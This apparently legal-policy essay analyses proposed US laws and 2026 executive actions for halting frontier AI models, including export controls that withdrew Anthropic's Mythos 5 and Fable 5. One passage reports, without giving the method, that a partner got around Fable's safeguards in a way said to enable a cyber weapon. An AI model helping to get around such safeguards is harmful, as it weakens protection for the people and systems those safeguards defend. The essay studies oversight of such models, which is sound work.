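Under Anthropic's draft, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, who would make the final decision. Baker Botts explains that all other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. The draft names three dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control), fewer than the FRONTIER Act does. For example, the draft might not cover a model that could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon.

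The draft remains private, so its exact words, and any time limit on the judge's order, are not public.

Anthropic would be one of the companies subject to the law, so it has an interest in keeping the federal power narrow. Involving a judge would make it harder for the government to impose an order on the company. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, when investors would have had reason to prefer a predictable regulator. These facts do not make the draft bad law, but Congress should not treat it as neutral technical advice.

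The company's public position has since broadened. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would include independent testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors. "Unsafe" could cover far more than the draft's three dangers, and a power to block models need not depend on a judge. Common Dreams reports that AI safety experts thought the outline would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

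### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Required finding | Deadlines | Court review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | 10 days to request a hearing, 30 to decide | District court in Washington, after a final order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| Trahan's revision, summary only | Officials could order corrections | Developer has not adequately reduced risk | No bill text | No bill text | No bill text |
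| AI Kill Switch Act, July text | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident has occurred" | 48 hours to petition, five days to answer | Appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | None |
| Anthropic's draft, summary only | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk above set figures, from three sources | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | A judge decides before the halt | Not public |

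On 19 November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of another proposal, the bipartisan SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline has no operative words for a court to interpret. Under Senator Mark Warner's separate SAFE AI Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing and verifying models.

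Two other bills would apply before a model is released. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine models for dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government missed the deadline. Delay would therefore favour the developer, whereas it would favour the government under the AI Kill Switch Act.

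The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause development of AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Congress would decide to stop development, so that part of the bill delegates little. But the executive would control how long the pause lasted, because it could staff the department and write the rules quickly or slowly.

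### Would the broadest power survive?

Trahan's revision probably has the broadest trigger for intervening in how a developer manages its models, since an official would not have to wait for an incident or an imminent danger. If Congress enacted it with the July definition of acceptable risk, Commerce could order a developer to add safeguards to a model whose catastrophic risk outweighs its benefits. The developer could then sue, arguing that Congress let an official decide how many possible deaths a medical breakthrough is worth.

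The developer would probably lose. Congress would have stated a policy, that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, and set boundaries by limiting the power to frontier models and defined kinds of harm. The Supreme Court accepted "requisite to protect the public health" without a number in *Whitman*, and "sufficient" in *Consumers' Research*. The developer's best reply would be Kagan's remark that decisions affecting the whole economy require more guidance, but the clean air standards in *Whitman* also affected the whole economy.

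If the revision used only the word "adequately", without defining it, the challenge would have a better chance. A court would probably still uphold the law by finding the missing direction in the law's purpose and other provisions, as four justices did in *Gundy*.

An older case, *Touby v. United States* (1991), supports the emergency orders. The Court unanimously upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general had to consider the drug's pattern of abuse and its risk to public health. Violating the ban was a crime, as violating a FRONTIER Act order could be. The government knows much more about how people abuse drugs than about how a frontier model might cause a catastrophe, but this matters more to whether the evidence supports a particular order than to whether Congress can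 authorise one.

Gorsuch's test would separate the bills more sharply. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to find that a particular kind of danger existed and exceeded a stated size, which looks like fact-finding, though "near-term" leaves some policy to the judge. Under Trahan's revision, an official would weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, which Gorsuch would probably regard as a decision for Congress. The July text of the FRONTIER Act falls between them. It has figures for harm, but "material" doesn't specify how probable the harm must be.

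Giving the decision to a judge probably would not create a separate constitutional problem. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a federal judge suspend a strike for up to 80 days if the strike would endanger national health or safety. In 1959 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the act that stopped a national steel strike, rejecting the argument that Congress had given judges a non-judicial task. Anthropic's draft resembles that law but applies to dangerous models instead of strikes.

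The FRONTIER Act's limits on court review are more legally vulnerable than its delegation of power. In *Touby*, the law barred a direct challenge to a temporary drug ban, but a defendant could still contest the ban when prosecuted for breaking it. The FRONTIER Act appears to bar courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order is issued, except for constitutional claims against the law itself. An executive prosecuted for defying a provisional order might therefore be unable to argue in court that the order rested on a factual mistake. A judge could well hold that due process requires allowing that defence. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the defence into the text.

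### What the grant of power covers

A developer challenging an official's action would usually do better to argue that the law doesn't authorise it than that Congress could not have authorised it. A judge can accept the first argument without striking down an act of Congress.

The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days. If the under secretary required every framework to adopt the 1 in 10,000 limit from the New York example, the rule would become a binding limit on release, because a developer's framework must include protocols to mitigate catastrophic risk and the developer must follow its framework.

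Commerce would argue that "minimum requirements" expressly grants it discretion, which courts must respect under *Loper Bright*. The developer would answer that the listed contents of a framework concern information about how a company sets its own thresholds. The bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that the developer chooses them. The developer would also argue that a limit that could stop the release of the most valuable models raises a major question. The developer would have the better argument, for much the same reasons as in New York.

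Congress could change the result by adding one sentence: "The Under Secretary may by regulation set the maximum acceptable probability of catastrophic harm." The major questions argument would then be very weak, because the law would explicitly grant the disputed power. Opponents could still bring a nondelegation challenge, but under *Whitman* it would probably fail if the law specified what the under secretary must weigh.

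The same problem affects corrections. The July text requires the under secretary's rules on verifiers to include "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". A court would probably read this as a power over verifiers, because the phrase is in a list about licensing and supervising them, and only they can lose a licence. An official might still claim that it allows the government to make developers correct their safeguards. Trahan's revision would grant that power over developers directly.

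The AI Kill Switch Act leaves unclear how much the secretary could change when told to "update" its definitions. The secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that, considering factors that include "such other factors as the Secretary determines relevant". The bill initially covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing power. Raising that figure to $150 million to reflect higher prices would be an ordinary update, but lowering it to $100,000 and removing the $500 million revenue requirement would bring in a large part of the software industry.

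The Supreme Court rejected a similar expansion in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). A law let the education secretary "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency, and the secretary invoked it to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The Court held that "modify" allowed only modest changes. A court could interpret "update" just as narrowly and keep the rest of the act. The FRONTIER Act avoids this dispute by letting the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper models become dangerous.

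### The argument over a stricter doctrine

Those who want courts to enforce the nondelegation doctrine more strictly think Congress avoids responsibility by writing vague laws. Gorsuch argued in *Gundy* that the Constitution makes legislation difficult on purpose, so that a law needs broad agreement and voters know whom to blame for it. An official can change a policy without broad agreement and without voters knowing whom to blame. Frontier AI makes this concern more serious because one order could destroy much of a company's value, and an administration could use a broad power to favour some developers over others. Tuli's argument about fair notice also supports this view.

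Kagan gave the main reply in *Gundy*, writing that if the registration law was unconstitutional, so was most of government, because Congress constantly relies on officials to carry out its general policies. Her dissent in *Loper Bright* was about interpretation rather than delegation, but in it she asked what rules would constrain AI's development. She predicted that judges would now have a commanding role in such questions, though in her view they lack the expertise for it.

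Safety groups want Congress to delegate more. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must keep its authority to act even if private companies eventually take over most safety checks. Under a stricter doctrine on delegation, binding standards would still be allowed, but Congress would have to write more of their content itself. If Congress could not agree on that content, developers would continue to choose their own limits.

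The disagreement depends partly on how fast Congress can respond to a danger it did not foresee. Anthropic's short list of risks would satisfy a strict court, but if a fourth kind of danger appeared during an election campaign, Commerce might have no power to act until Congress passed an amendment. Under Trahan's revision, officials could probably act at once, but voters would have to trust the officials' judgement about how much risk was acceptable.

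Congress can reduce this conflict without waiting for the Supreme Court to change its test. It could let Commerce respond quickly to a new danger by setting an emergency risk limit, which would expire after a year unless Congress passed a law to keep it.

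## Federal action in 2026 under older, broad powers

Because Congress has passed no frontier AI law, federal officials have relied on statutes written for other purposes and on agreements with companies. In their most forceful action, on 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that an executive order issued ten days earlier had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

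### Eighteen days in June

The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

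Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in Commerce's regulations, applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain or use an item. Neither provision defines how large a risk must be to be unacceptable, so Commerce decides.

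The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg printed it four days later. The stated reason was the risk that Anthropic's models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

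*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares a fuller justification from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, with Anthropic's account. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other companies' public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

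On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. These commitments have no published end date. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for reimposing them and no provision for a hearing or appeal.

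Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, defended the action before a House committee in July. He testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, because "is informed" letters do not require such a review.

### Whether using a model is an export

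Commerce's legal theory was new. The department's regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An Anthropic engineer who works with a model's weights may well receive technology in this sense, but an ordinary user only sends a question and receives an answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for treating that exchange as a release. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as one. Its regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from this type of export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in three opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January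 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can collect many of Fable's answers and train its own model on them, so access can transfer much of the model's ability. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers are themselves "technology" because they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. That theory fits an answer that contains working attack code. But the letter restricted the whole model, even for tasks such as translating an email, and it applied to Canadians as well as Chinese intelligence officers.

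### Court review and the export exemption

A court can ordinarily set aside a federal agency's decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the government had cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant facts and explain how they support its choice. The government failed this test because it never explained why it did not simply require airbags. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed the reason was contrived.

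Under this standard, a judge could have asked Lutnick why a risk from a few countries justified a worldwide order, and why he did not restrict other models that could find the same flaws. The judge might also have asked whether hostility to Anthropic played a part. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was targeting it. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick similar questions about his evidence and criteria, and also asked who would decide whether to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

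A judge probably could not have required answers, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the exemption barred ordinary review. The company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but only by showing an obvious violation of the statute. Under *Loper Bright*, a challenger normally needs only the better reading of the law. Challengers can also still bring constitutional claims despite the exemption.

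In their letter, the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. If that process applied to Anthropic's models, a court might have treated skipping it as an obvious violation. Commerce would have replied that the act separately allows interim controls. Anthropic could not safely have tested the point by ignoring the order, because a person who wilfully violates export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years.

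Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's statutory authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the order. Even when the plaintiff doesn't drop the case, courts often dismiss it once the government has lifted the restriction. In 2007, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed a dispute over arms-export licences after the State Department ended its policy of refusing them.

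Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man challenge his placement on the No Fly List even after the government had removed him, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. Lutnick had expressly kept the power to reimpose the controls. But once a customer has its product back, it has little reason to keep paying lawyers for a ruling that would mostly help others.

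### "Unfair or deceptive" practices

Courts do have their ordinary power to review the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in almost any industry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions reports that the commission is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. An FTC official told Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry also covered Anthropic and other developers.

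Congress narrowed the word "unfair" in 1994. A practice is now unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. The commission makes the initial decision on whether a practice is unfair or a claim is deceptive, and the accused company can contest that decision in court.

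Two data-security cases suggest how far the commission could go against a frontier developer. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the commission sue a hotel group over weak cybersecurity, even though the commission had issued no rules on how much security was enough. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. The commission could therefore accuse a developer of careless testing of dangerous models without first writing a rule, but any order would have to specify the changes the developer must make.

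The Hugging Face attack does not fit the unfairness test well, because the direct victim was a company and the attack did no serious damage. A broken public promise about safety would be easier to prosecute as deception.

### The evaluation framework and the accord

The executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would use the model first. National security and cybersecurity officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the process is classified, developers cannot look up the test in advance and the public cannot check whether officials apply it evenly.

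Joining is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow this path. In June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

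President Trump and six technology executives signed a broader agreement on 29 September. News reports call it either the White House Accord or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* gives a full title that contains both names. The signatories, whose wording The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, each promised to:

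- implement "robust internal controls" over models during training and deployment
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the results

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intended. Suppose a developer designs its controls to stop a release only if the model can attack a power grid without human help. An auditor could give the company a clean report even if it released a model that can do so with a little help. Illinois's audits have the same weakness, but Illinois at least requires developers to publish a framework and a redacted audit report, and the accord does not.

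Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord's flexibility but asks which agency would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution. It notes that the FTC might punish a signatory for breaking its public promise. Such a case would be simple if the company never hired an auditor, but very hard if its controls were merely weak.

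In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of federal officials, including the FTC's chairman, to coordinate AI policy. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said it would work with the Justice Department and the FTC and audit how companies carry out the accord, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. The government may become a second judge of compliance, but it has no agreed standard to apply. When Trump announced the force, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew what authority its leader would have.

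### When a request becomes coercion

The First Amendment limits how officials may informally pressure companies. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if true, this violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten legal action to punish or suppress the group's speech.

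To separate persuasion from threats, courts look at what the official said, what power the official had, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Cato Institute reports a remark that meets several of these criteria. Emil Michael, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

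*Vullo* helps a developer only if the official is targeting speech. Suppose an official threatens export controls unless a company delays a model that can write attack code. The company would first have to persuade a court that releasing the model is speech, and the government would answer that it is restricting a dangerous capability. If the official makes the threat because the model's answers are "too woke", *Vullo* applies directly. The company would still need evidence of the threat, which may have been made in private. Damages would be even harder to win. In 2025, an appeals court ruled that the NRA could not collect them from Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

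### Power without a frontier statute

The Cato Institute argues that the executive can now withdraw a model without meeting a threshold, publishing its reasons or allowing an appeal. An open-ended statute would at least give a judge words to apply. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, similarly complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules.

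Export controls rest on a statute, so the argument's suggestion that no statute binds the executive is too strong. A company can also bring constitutional claims. But the exemption from ordinary review removes most of the protection that a statute usually provides, as a comparison with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders shows.

| | Export controls on Anthropic | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
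| Finding | "Unacceptable risk" of foreign military-intelligence use | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Chance to fix the problem first | Not required | Required, unless the danger leaves no time |
| Written reasons | No detailed reasons required | Required for a final order |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| Court review of the facts | Largely barred | After a final order |

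The bill might not have helped Anthropic sooner. In the earlier example, a developer waited 40 days before a court could hear its objection to the facts, more than twice as long as the June controls lasted. The bill's main advantages are that officials would have to find a specified kind of danger and justify each renewal.

Defenders of broad powers reply that officials need latitude in emergencies and when information must stay secret. If criminals could use Fable to break into hospitals, even a month of public comment would be too long, and publishing the technique would help them. A list of forbidden capabilities might also miss the next danger. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Michael prefers to enforce existing laws when problems occur, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject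 government stakes*.

This reply is convincing for the first few days of an order but much weaker after two weeks of daily talks, when officials have had time to write down their reasons. Secrecy doesn't rule out review either. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, though the government could withhold the classified evidence. The House members who wrote to Lutnick also offered to discuss the matter in a classified session.

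Commerce could make its power more predictable without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish a control with technical thresholds, using a category its regulations already reserve for newly controlled items. Officials could still send an urgent letter about a danger the thresholds missed and, after the danger had passed, publish the test they had applied.
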